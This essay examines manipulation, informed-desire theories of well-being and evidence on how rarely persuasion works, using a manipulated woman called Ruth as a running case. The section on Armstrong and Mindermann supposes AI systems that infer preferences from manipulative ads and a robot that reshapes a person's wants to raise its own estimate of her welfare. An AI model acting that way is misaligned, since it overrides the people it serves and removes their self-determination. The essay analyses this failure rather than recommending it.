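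Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, A+, who is the same person as A but has complete information and unlimited powers of imagination. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want", as quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*. Railton uses what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for himself, because the two are in different positions. A smoker who already knew everything about lung disease would have no use for a leaflet about it, but she would want her ignorant self to read one.

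Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. Lonnie's position is much like that of Harsanyi's Ron, but Railton thinks that people often discover what helps them by trial and error. Lonnie happens to drink a clear liquid, feels better, and gradually comes to want clear liquids whenever he is ill.

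Martin has cut Ruth off from most of this feedback. When she is miserable, he tells her it is a sign of progress, and she no longer sees the friends who might have disagreed.

Information would help Ruth if she were staying because of a false belief, for example that Martin was spending her savings on a clinic. But she might learn everything, including that he has done the same to other women, and still want to stay. Brandt accepted that a desire which survives full exposure to the facts counts as rational. If Martin persuaded Ruth thoroughly enough, her desire to stay could therefore pass Brandt's test. Railton's adviser doesn't clearly help either, because a fully informed Ruth would tell her to run if the adviser were Ruth at 23, but might tell her to stay if it were Ruth at 26.

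#### Problems with the adviser

The adviser is hard to describe even when nobody has interfered. To say which life would be best for Ruth, she has to know what living each one is like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the paper by the blogger Gwern, distinguishes two ways the adviser might learn about the lives. She might live them one after another, but then the earlier lives change her, and she can't find out what a later one is like for someone who has known nothing else. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but then she judges each life from within it, and someone still has to weigh those judgements against each other.

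Gwern replies that Sobel asks for an adviser who never makes a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other moral theory. A commenter on the outline adds that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, we could say that neither life is better for her. This is similar to Thoma's point about the woman choosing a flat. Together the two replies make Sobel's objection much less damaging in practice, because someone who wonders whether Ruth should leave doesn't need a perfect ranking of every life she could lead.

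Connie Rosati made a different objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. She argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that the adviser may care about other things. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may have no empathy, but her adviser needs it to understand how she hurts them. It is then unclear why she should be moved by what someone so unlike her wants for her. Zhuang makes a similar point about a man who would love music if he knew enough about it but feels nothing for it now.

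Rosati also doubted that any adviser could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity, because only someone with no settled character could do so, and such a person would have no basis for preferring either. Norlin answers that the adviser needs to know only what the woman herself is capable of knowing, and would then remain recognisably the same woman.

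That is a good answer for most people, but it doesn't help much with Ruth. An adviser who still valued independence would seem to her like somebody else, and one who had stopped valuing it might agree with Martin. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that a person's informed self can reasonably want her actual self to want only what the informed self could reliably communicate to her. If Martin has taught Ruth to treat every criticism as an attack, her informed self could communicate very little.

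Another challenge is to explain why we should consult an informed self at all. In 2005 David Enoch compared doing so to putting a new battery in a watch. We replace the battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, someone who thinks a person's own desires make things good for her seems to have no reason to replace those desires with better-informed ones.

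Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends the informed self against this objection, although he had attacked a demanding version of the idea fifteen years earlier. He argues that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should rinse the toothpaste out of her mouth first, and this doesn't assume that one flavour is the correct one. Sobel's reply seems right, but it also shows a limit of the informed-desire theory. The theory justifies telling Ruth the facts, but she now sees her life with Martin accurately and likes it.

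We could instead say that Ruth's life is bad whatever she thinks of it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes theories on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If friendship and independence are among the good things, Ruth is badly off. But the nun may be badly off too, and we would no longer be judging either woman by her own standard.

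### Endorsement and history

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from most animals in having desires about their desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to be free of it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. His willing addict craves the drug just as much but is content to crave it. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and Alexander's distinction between goals and urges applies much the same idea to psychiatry. That distinction explains why the smoker who signs a contract differs from Ann, who likes smoking and is happy to like it.

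Ruth is like Frankfurt's willing addict. She wants to serve Martin and is glad that she wants to, so she has no inner conflict on this account. Frankfurt explicitly held that how a person came to identify with a desire does not affect whether she acts freely. But if Martin could produce the desire, he could presumably also produce the gladness, and it is hard to see why the gladness should have more authority than the desire.

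Some philosophers think that whether a person is self-governing depends partly on how she came to have her values. In 1995 Alfred Mele imagined a dean who wants an easy-going philosopher to publish more. The dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give the philosopher the values of a colleague who works all hours. The two women now think alike, and both endorse their devotion to work. Mele argues that only the colleague is self-governing, because the brainwashers bypassed the other woman's ability to control her own mind and left her with values she can't shed.

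This argument is convincing for brainwashing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls "global manipulation". The entry notes that few philosophers have asked how it relates to ordinary manipulation. Ruth's case falls somewhere between the two. She thought about each of Martin's requests and agreed to it, and the requests grew over time.

John Christman's test suits Ruth better. He proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. He added that her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that prevents her from reflecting properly. If someone had shown Ruth at 23 a film of the next three years, she would have changed her telephone number to avoid Martin. At 26, she might watch the same film and feel grateful for his patience,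 but Christman's added condition gives us a reason to discount her gratitude, because she is exhausted and Martin is the only person she talks to.

A convent can be tiring and isolated too. But a novice usually knows the rules before she enters and lives under them for several years before taking final vows, and she can leave during that time. If she looked back at how she came to want this life, she would mostly find things people had told her about in advance.

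The history of a value doesn't settle whether it is good for the person who holds it. A man whose father bullied him into practising the piano may have hated every lesson but, at forty, love playing more than anything else. By Christman's test the love may not be fully his own, yet nobody would think playing is against his interests. A bad history seems more useful as a reason to distrust what someone says about her own life. In Ruth's case, we have reason to look for other evidence, but we can't predict from the history what that evidence will show.

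### What counts as manipulation

Most people would say that Martin manipulated Ruth, and defining manipulation might show what he did wrong. It helps to set aside some similar kinds of influence first.

A robber who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim by changing her options. She still reasons clearly, which is why she hands over the money. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

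Deceiving someone means giving her a false belief. Many manipulators do this, but people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, whenever a man's sister is about to refuse him something, he can manipulate her by bringing up the time he lent her money.

Nudges leave people free to ignore them, and some, such as a reminder to pay a bill, are plainly innocent. Others are doubtful. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if he says that 10% die. Defenders of nudges reply, as Sunstein and Thaler do about the cafeteria, that he has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a surgeon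 who picks the wording that gets him the answer he wants can't excuse himself by saying he had to word it somehow.

#### Three definitions

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be manipulative if it worked, but a road sign warning of deer would not be. Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because some decisions call for more thought than others.

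But some attitudes call for no deliberation. People don't reason their way into finding someone attractive. If a jealous friend kept showing a woman unpleasant pictures alongside those of a man she liked until she no longer found him attractive, this would look like manipulation, even though her attraction never needed deliberation. Sunstein admits in a footnote that such cases may fall outside his definition.

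Robert Noggle's definition can handle the case of the jealous friend. He proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. On his view, to manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

Noggle's definition has trouble with a teenager who nags her father for a new phone. The father has no false beliefs. He correctly expects the nagging to continue until he gives in, and his irritation is suitable. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover such cases. He now says that manipulation works by causing some kind of mistake, and that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. This fits a father who thinks he shouldn't buy the phone but buys it anyway. But if he sensibly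 decides that a quiet house is worth the price of the phone, he has made no mistake, even though his daughter did the same thing in both cases.

Noggle's original version also judges an influence by what the influencer regards as ideal, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classifies it as one of these accounts. If Martin sincerely believes that serving him is the highest calling, then by his own standards he has improved Ruth's beliefs and desires, and on this version he strangely hasn't manipulated her. Other philosophers avoid this result by asking whether her beliefs and desires really are faulty, but then somebody has to decide what Ruth ought to want.

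*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses more on how online manipulation harms people's autonomy than on the money it costs them. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a shop that releases a scent to change its customers' moods, but it fits guilt trips and peer pressure poorly because they are hard to miss.

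Susser and his co-authors reply that people who notice an influence can take it into account, so a guilt trip that someone recognizes is either coercion or a bad reason that she accepts. They underestimate how well pressure can work on someone who notices it. Ruth may know that Martin sulks for days whenever she calls her sister, but she still dreads the sulking, and in time she stops calling.

Perhaps no definition of manipulation will cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who think the word refers to a loose cluster of features, such as pressure, concealment and exploiting weaknesses, none of which is always present. It also cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that we should often avoid the word and ask which feature of an influence is troubling.

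Manipulation doesn't always override a person's considered interests, and other kinds of influence can override them too. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her emotions to stop her. The friend might have done better to find another way, but the manipulation helps her do what she has already decided is best. Sunstein likewise says that a smoker who desperately wants to quit may gain a great deal from manipulation. Conversely, a doctor who in good faith gives Beth an outdated figure for the risk of smoking may lead her to act against her considered interests without manipulating her.

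### Three routes to an override

Giving someone a false belief can lead her to act against her considered interests. If an advertisement wrongly convinces Beth that the risk is 5%, her values and self-control don't change. She still wants to avoid illness, but she pursues that goal badly because she is mistaken about the risk.

Another way to override someone's interests is to weaken her self-control, or to take advantage of a moment when it is already weak. Salesmen weaken it by hurrying people, and interrogators by keeping them awake. The shop that sends the smoker an honest offer at six every evening tells her nothing false, and her opinion of smoking is the same the next morning. A night's sleep or blocking the shop's number might protect her, but more facts wouldn't.

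The last way is to alter her values, which leaves an observer with the least evidence. She will usually object to the first two kinds of influence once she knows the truth or has calmed down. But she may have no complaint about the third, so the observer has to judge by what she used to want or how she came to change.

Real cases can involve both changing someone's mind and overriding their interests, and the order can be informative. In Ruth's first month at the centre, Martin got her to give him $2,000 by lying that all the other members had done the same. She had been telling her sister for a year that she was saving for a flat, so the gift went against what she wanted at the time, whatever she thinks of it now. People who end up endorsing their own exploitation often have a few transactions like this from before their values changed. An observer can judge those transactions without deciding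 whether the person's earlier or later values are the real ones.

### Measuring an override by regret

In an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define an override mathematically. They had in mind computer systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude, from the sales, that people really like the products. Their idea is to compare how well a person does, by her own reward function, under each of the things an influencer could do. If *V*(*a*) is her score when the influencer does *a*, then

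regret of *a* = (the highest *V* she could get from any action open to the influencer) − *V*(*a*)

An action overrides her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret.

The smoker with present bias provides a simple case. As before, a pack brings her 6 units of pleasure today and 10 of harm tomorrow, which she halves in the evening. Suppose the walk to the shop costs her 2 units. In the evening the pack scores 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, so she stays in. A seller can leave her alone or bring a pack to her door, which saves her the walk. If he comes, the pack scores 1 and she buys it. (We can ignore the price.)

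| What the seller does | What she does | Her score if tomorrow counts fully | Her score if tomorrow counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | Stays in | 0 | 0 |
| Comes to the door | Buys a pack | −4 | 1 |

If tomorrow counts fully, the visit has a regret of 0 − (−4) = 4 and leaving her alone has a regret of 0, so the seller has overridden her interests. If her evening view is the right one, the visit has a regret of 0 and leaving her alone has a regret of 1, so he has done her a small service. The formula doesn't determine which column is right, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why her behaviour doesn't either. Someone has to establish what she wants before calculating any regret.

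Armstrong and Mindermann point out a flaw in the definition that remains even with the right column. If the smoker lived in a flat above the shop, she would smoke every evening when left alone. Her doctor could say nothing or prescribe a drug that removes the craving. Saying nothing would leave her at −4 and the drug would leave her at 0, so saying nothing has a regret of 4, the same as the seller's visit. The definition has no natural starting point, so anyone who could make a person more rational and doesn't counts as overriding her.

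Conversely, and more alarmingly, a surgeon who operated on her brain against her will, so that she never wanted another cigarette, would have a regret of 0. Armstrong and Mindermann write in a footnote that their mathematics doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". They conclude that a robot doing its best to serve an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

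A robot that wasn't sure what she wanted could be worse. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that any new wants it gave her would count as her real ones. If it leaves her alone, she scores 10 either way. If it makes her crave something very easy to supply, she scores 300 if the new wants are real and 0 if they aren't, which averages 15. So it changes her, even though it is 95% sure this will make her worse off.

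We can partly fix this by comparing what a person does under an influence with what she would have done without it. By this measure, the seller's visit leaves her 4 units worse off, and the doctor's silence leaves her no worse off. The surgery still counts as an improvement, but overriding someone's interests is only one way to wrong her. Cutting into her brain without her consent is wrong even if she does better afterwards by her own standards.

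### What would show that someone was overridden

Changing someone's opinion is not the same as overriding their interests. If a campaign persuades a man who opposed a tobacco tax to support it, he may have been convinced by a good argument or a bad one. Either way, his change of opinion doesn't by itself show that he has acted against what he wants for his own life.

To show that an influencer overrode a person's interest, an observer needs evidence of that interest that doesn't depend on the disputed influence. The evidence might be what the person said beforehand, what she gave up to pursue the interest, or what she says when the influencer isn't there. The observer must also show that she acted against the interest and served it less well than she would have if the influencer had left her alone. Finally, the observer has to check that she hadn't revised the interest in the meantime for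 reasons she could assess. A smoker who signed the contract in January may have reconsidered by June and decided, like Ann, that she would rather smoke.

Someone who sends his savings to a swindler for shares in a mine that doesn't exist easily meets this standard, because he wanted a return and would have kept his money if he had known the truth. Beth meets it if a misleading advertisement told her 5% and she quits when she hears the right figure. The smoker who gets the evening offer meets it if she has signed a contract to quit, still wants to quit the next morning, and would have stayed at home without the offer. If she would have walked to the shop anyway, the shop has taken advantage of her weakness but hasn't changed what she did.

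Ruth's gift of $2,000 meets it too. Her decision at 26 to stay with Martin is much harder to judge. The best evidence would be what she wants after several months away from him, when she has slept properly, understands his methods and has spent some time with her sister. If she then wants nothing more to do with him, that is good evidence that staying was against her interests. If she goes back, an observer may still think that Martin has ruined her life, but must base that judgment on what she wanted at 23 or on the observer's own idea of a good life, and should say which.

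## The case that people are hard to push against their interests

Martin had three years and most of Ruth's attention, but people who try to influence strangers usually have only a thirty-second television advertisement or a leaflet. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by advertisers, preachers or dictators. He thinks people err far more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

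### Why gullible people would stop listening

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier started from an argument that Richard Dawkins and a colleague made about animals. When one animal signals to another, both have to benefit on average, or the signalling won't last. If signals mostly harmed the animals that heeded them, those animals would evolve to ignore them, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight.

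Even enemies can communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump up and down when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs learn which animals would outrun them, and both sides avoid a wasted chase. A foetus and its mother share many more interests, but the foetus has no hard-to-fake way to show how much food it needs. It releases hormones to get more from her, and she releases hormones to resist. She ends up giving about as much as she would have anyway.

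Mercier thinks that our distant ancestors, like chimpanzees today, ignored most of what others tried to tell them. A chimpanzee usually ignores someone pointing to where a thing is. Humans came to accept far more information. This was safe because they became better at judging it. In 2010 Dan Sperber, Mercier and several colleagues called this ability "epistemic vigilance". Mercier now calls it "open vigilance", because he thinks its main function is to let people learn from one another.

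The argument depends on averages, so it allows a good deal of harm. Suppose a woman follows 100 pieces of advice. Ninety-five gain her 1 unit each, and the other five are lies that lose her 10 units each. She ends up 45 units better off than if she had listened to nobody, so she has no reason to stop listening, even though the lies lost her 50. Evolution could prevent people from being exploitable at will by anyone and still leave them vulnerable to being ruined by a rare lie. It also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may differ from what a person would want for her own life on reflection.

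### How people check what they hear

People first compare a claim with what they already believe. If someone tells you there is an elephant in your garden, you will doubt it because it clashes with what you know. You might still accept a surprising claim if the speaker gives an argument you can follow, or if you trust the speaker. Trust depends partly on competence, so you would trust a friend who repairs computers to tell you which one to buy. It also depends on motive. You wouldn't trust even your brother's advice to fold if you were playing poker against him.

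Experiments suggest that people weigh what others tell them fairly sensibly. When people guess the length of the Nile and then hear a stranger's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. If the two can talk, the one who knows more has more influence. People who get a logic puzzle wrong usually change their minds when someone explains the right answer, even if they felt sure of their own. Mercier cites dozens or even hundreds of experiments in which people moved towards the evidence, and knows of only about two, among them some famous ones, in which evidence against a belief strengthened it.

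Mercier reads Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in a similar way. Volunteers gave another person apparently dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. According to UnHerd, Mercier points out that volunteers who took the situation at face value were less likely to obey than those who doubted it. Explanations that appealed to science also worked better than blunt orders.

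Mercier says that tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds, though many assume they are the easiest to persuade. The story that cinemas sold more Coca-Cola by flashing its name too briefly to notice was invented. During the Korean War, Chinese and Korean captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them study communism. Mercier recalls about two converts, who he says were pretending. The usual count of Americans who refused to go home is higher, at 21, but still very few out of several thousand prisoners.

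But exhausted people can act against their interests without believing anything new. Some American airmen captured in Korea confessed to germ warfare, though they knew they hadn't waged it. Being vigilant about what others say does little to protect someone whose self-control is failing. Mercier's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about Beth, because an advertiser would have to deceive her, but it offers almost no reassurance about the smoker who gets an honest offer of cigarettes at six every evening.

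### Beliefs that people don't act on

Some people think the earth is flat or that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, which seems odd if people are careful about what they believe. Mercier answers that people hold many such beliefs without acting on them.

Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them without further thought. If his wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly. People can be just as confident of their reflective beliefs, but these have little connection with what they do. For example, Mercier is certain that the earth is spinning, but this doesn't make him feel carsick.

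An employee who sees her boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet, or contact a journalist anonymously, because she is afraid. But a man who says the CIA murders anyone in its way will announce this at a public meeting and go home unafraid. In Pakistan, where people have good reason to fear the intelligence services, nobody organises conferences about the services' crimes. According to UnHerd, Mercier says that even vocal believers in a flat earth keep the idea apart from the rest of their lives.

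On this account, it makes sense to be careless about reflective beliefs because holding them does the believer little harm. A conspiracy theorist may even benefit from them, since other conspiracy theorists will admire his knowledge. Mercier adds that religious converts often join a group because they like the company and adopt its doctrines later.

Some people do act on strange beliefs, though. In 2016 a man fired a rifle in a Washington pizza restaurant after reading that politicians were running a child-abuse ring there. Most people who believed the story stayed at home, as Mercier would expect, but we can't use his distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs to predict who will act. If we call a belief reflective only after seeing that nobody acted on it, it is true by definition that reflective beliefs rarely affect behaviour. Mercier also concedes that a false belief can do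 dramatic harm to society even when holding it does no harm to the individual believer.

Parents who refuse vaccines are a harder case for Mercier, because their own children may suffer. He points out that these parents have all heard the accurate information somewhere and rejected it, so their problem is too much distrust. That seems right, but someone else may have taught them the distrust. Martin did something similar when he kept telling Ruth that her old friends didn't understand her, which made her more vigilant towards the wrong people.

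### Political campaigns

The best evidence on mass persuasion comes from election campaigns, because researchers can randomly choose who hears the message. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In most of the new experiments, a campaign organisation recruited voters for a long survey on many subjects. Its canvassers then visited them and talked to some about the candidates and to others about something unrelated. Later surveys asked all of them how they would vote.

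In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election won about 0.13 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every 800 voters contacted. The data were consistent with no effect, and with at most about one extra vote per 175 voters. For telephone calls and visits across the earlier and new experiments, the average gain was 0.58 points, which could also have been chance.

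The organisation's canvassers could persuade voters in other kinds of election. In a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Campaigns on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, gained about 3 points on average. Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because voters in these contests can't simply follow their party. Timing matters too. In one set of state elections, leaflets posted months in advance raised support by 3 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same leaflets had no clear effect when campaigns sent them later.

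An average effect near zero could hide large effects on some people or from some advertisements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects during the 2016 American presidential election. In 59 experiments over 29 weeks, they tested 49 real campaign advertisements on 34,000 people, who saw either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance and then answered questions about the candidates. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction the advertiser wanted. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise.

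Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found no more variation than chance would produce in three of their four statistical tests, and this result holds after the corrections in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on real votes when they randomly chose which areas would see a set of online advertisements.

#### Vulnerable minorities

These comparisons divide people by party and by state, so they could easily miss a minority who are vulnerable for some other reason, such as loneliness. An average gain of 0.7 points means seven more people in every thousand chose the advertiser's candidate, but it doesn't show whether those seven were barely undecided or would follow almost anyone.

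Campaigns can sometimes find the people who respond. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how the organisation they worked with ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to identify persuadable groups, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the organisation's usual way of choosing whom to visit. This evidence relies on stronger assumptions than the randomised experiments do, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the result could be a fluke. Even if it is, a swindler can make a living from a few persuadable people, far short of the thousands a campaign needs.

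#### Small effects on many people

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, are more impressed by advertising. They studied more than 4,500 American contests from 2000 to 2018. In one of their methods, they compared neighbouring counties in the same state that received different television stations and so saw different numbers of advertisements. Their estimates of what a candidate gains by showing 100 more advertisements than the opponent vary widely by office:

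| Office | Gain in share of the vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House of Representatives | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Voters know much less about candidates for treasurer than about candidates for president, so an advertisement for a treasurer candidate is more likely to tell them something new. Advertising seems to have its effects by changing whom people vote for, because it didn't consistently alter which party's supporters turned out.

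Small gains can still decide a close election. Sides and colleagues estimate that spending $10 million more than an opponent in one state might gain a presidential candidate 27,000 votes, more than the winning margin in Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) add that campaigns struggle to guess which advertisements will persuade. Testing them first mainly helps campaigns with enough money to show the best ones widely.

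This is a good reason to worry about money in politics. But a campaign can decide an election without having much power over individual voters. If a candidate wins because one voter in 800 switched, the campaign has changed almost nobody's opinion. None of these studies was designed to measure whether anyone acted against their considered interests.

It isn't clear how much of people's resistance to persuasion comes from vigilance. Mercier says people check less carefully when a belief does them little harm, and a single vote almost never affects the voter's own life, so his theory might lead us to expect careless voters. The contrast between general elections and primaries suggests that party loyalty accounts for much of the resistance. Mercier could answer that this loyalty is itself one of the beliefs people check messages against.

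### Advertisements for products

Companies get similarly poor results from advertising their products. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 brands of packaged goods in American shops. Comparing a company's sales with its advertising can mislead, because the company may advertise most where and when people already want the product. But companies buy most television time in bulk and well in advance, so exactly when and where an advertisement appears is partly accidental. Shapiro and colleagues used this accidental variation to estimate how advertising affects sales, after allowing for prices, seasons and differences between shops.

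For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%, and doubling advertising would raise them by about 1%. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Earlier published research had reported average effects more than six times as large, perhaps partly because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

Mercier gives a reason not to read too much into such figures. Many brands of toothpaste, detergent or milk are practically identical, so a shopper who picks one because of an appealing advertisement has lost nothing. Her choice isn't evidence that she is gullible and, by the same reasoning, ignoring the advertisement wouldn't show that she is vigilant. *Book Review*, a review of Mercier on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, replies that when products are alike, sellers can still exploit how easily people respond to small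 cues. If the advertised detergent costs 50 cents more than an identical one, the shopper who buys it loses 50 cents. Advertising for a product that seriously harms its buyers would be a better test of Mercier's view. An advertisement that made Beth think the risk of smoking was 5% would matter even if it worked on very few people.

Shapiro and colleagues found that for more than 80% of the brands, the company would have made more money by advertising a little less in a given week, and that only a third of the brands earned back what they spent on advertising overall. This happened even though the companies had a great deal at stake and plenty of data. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers relied on faulty analyses, and that others feared for their careers if anyone found out that the advertising lost money. Politicians also have trouble learning from experience because, as The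 New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out, no candidate will willingly stop advertising to see what happens. Without such a test, even professionals can waste money on advertising for years.

### Nazi propaganda

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected records of Hitler's speeches from 1927 to 1933 and compared how the vote changed in places where he did and didn't speak. The University of Konstanz, where Selb works, describes the speeches' effect on the Nazi party's results as "negligible". The finding is relevant because people who think propaganda can make a population believe anything often cite Nazi Germany.

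IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* reports one exception. In the second round of the 1932 presidential election, Hitler's speeches gained him one or two percentage points where he held rallies. The campaign was unusually short, and his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances.

Radio had a larger effect. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. In 1929 the government added political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis off the air. In January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations. Adena and colleagues calculated signal strength in each place and compared how votes changed where people could and couldn't receive the broadcasts. They estimate that hostile radio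 reduced the Nazi vote by 4.1 percentage points in the 1930 election, and that five weeks of friendly radio raised it by 2.9 points in March 1933, about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous election. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote that March, when they were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking opponents' meetings.

Once the Nazis were in power, the effect of their radio broadcasts depended heavily on what listeners already thought. The broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. They reduced both in places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts must have changed some listeners' minds, though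 not always in the direction the Nazis wanted. If the broadcasts had only signalled that persecution would go unpunished, they shouldn't have reduced it anywhere.

Mercier can fairly claim this as support, since people accepted a message that fitted their views and rejected one that didn't. But the reviewer at Traditions of Conflict argues that if people readily believe whatever fits their existing views, a deceiver only has to find out what those views are. Many Germans who disliked Jews in 1930 had never denounced a neighbour. Getting such a person to denounce one takes considerable influence, even if the person's opinions hardly change.

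Schools are even harder for Mercier to explain. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, found that decades after the war, Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s still had much more negative views of Jews than other Germans did. The difference appeared in average opinions as well as in the number of extremists. It was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so older prejudice mattered too. But a child who hears the same message from teachers for years, and seldom hears anyone contradict it, has very little to check it against.

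### Caplan's puzzle about stubbornness

In December 2010 Bryan Caplan pointed out on EconLog that two common claims in psychology are hard to reconcile. One is that people are stubborn, which is why disagreements last so long. The other is that people are easy to manipulate, because influences they don't notice contaminate their thinking. Caplan concluded that people are usually stubborn and that psychologists have exaggerated how easy people are to manipulate.

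He also doubts that people only look stubborn because manipulators are pulling them equally hard in opposite directions. If that were so, he says, one more slippery argument should tip the balance, and in his experience it doesn't.

This reply assumes that a new argument has as much force as the earlier ones. Suppose a man has heard 100 arguments for a tobacco tax and 100 against it. If he adds up their force, one more argument for it will move him as far as the first one did. If he goes by the share of arguments in favour, it will move him only from 50% to 50.2%. In the second case he would be hard to move now, even though arguments had shaped his opinion.

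Kalla and Broockman's experiments help decide between these explanations. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which voters heard the message, and an opposing campaign couldn't have replied to just those voters without knowing who they were. So replies from opponents can't explain why the message had so little effect. Repeated canvassing can't explain it either, because the vast majority of the voters had received no other visit of this kind. Sides and colleagues likewise found little sign that television advertisements lose force as their number grows, except at very high levels. Caplan therefore seems to be right about general elections, where one more attempt to persuade voters usually has very little effect.

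Opposing influences partly cancel out over a whole campaign. Sides and colleagues note that the two sides usually match each other's advertising, so neither gains much from it. Hitler's speeches had a clear effect only when his opponent did not go out to campaign.

Both claims that puzzled Caplan may also be true, but about different subjects. The students who let two random digits influence what they would pay for a keyboard had probably never thought about its price. Most would have been much harder to sway on which party to vote for. Even in politics, a voter who is stubborn about the president can be easily persuaded about the state treasurer.

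Stubbornness can also be the result of earlier manipulation. An observer who first met Ruth at 26 would find her very hard to influence, because she would calmly reject every argument for leaving Martin. The Germans who kept the prejudices they learned at school into old age were stubborn too. We can therefore infer little about how a person formed her views from the fact that she resists persuasion today.

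### Where vigilance fails

Mercier once gave twenty euros to a well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi to the hospital. The man gave him a business card and promised that his secretary would repay him, but the doctor and the secretary were both invented. Mercier compares him to Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a confidence man, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet strangers as if he knew them, complain that people no longer trusted one another, and ask whether they would trust him with their watch, which some handed over and never got back.

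Mercier thinks that many of Thompson's victims had doubts but were too embarrassed to show them. Traditions of Conflict takes the same story as evidence that manipulation is common, since every society has rules of politeness that someone can exploit. One anecdote can't show how common manipulation is. But if Mercier is right, vigilance made many of the victims doubt Thompson, and they still lost their watches.

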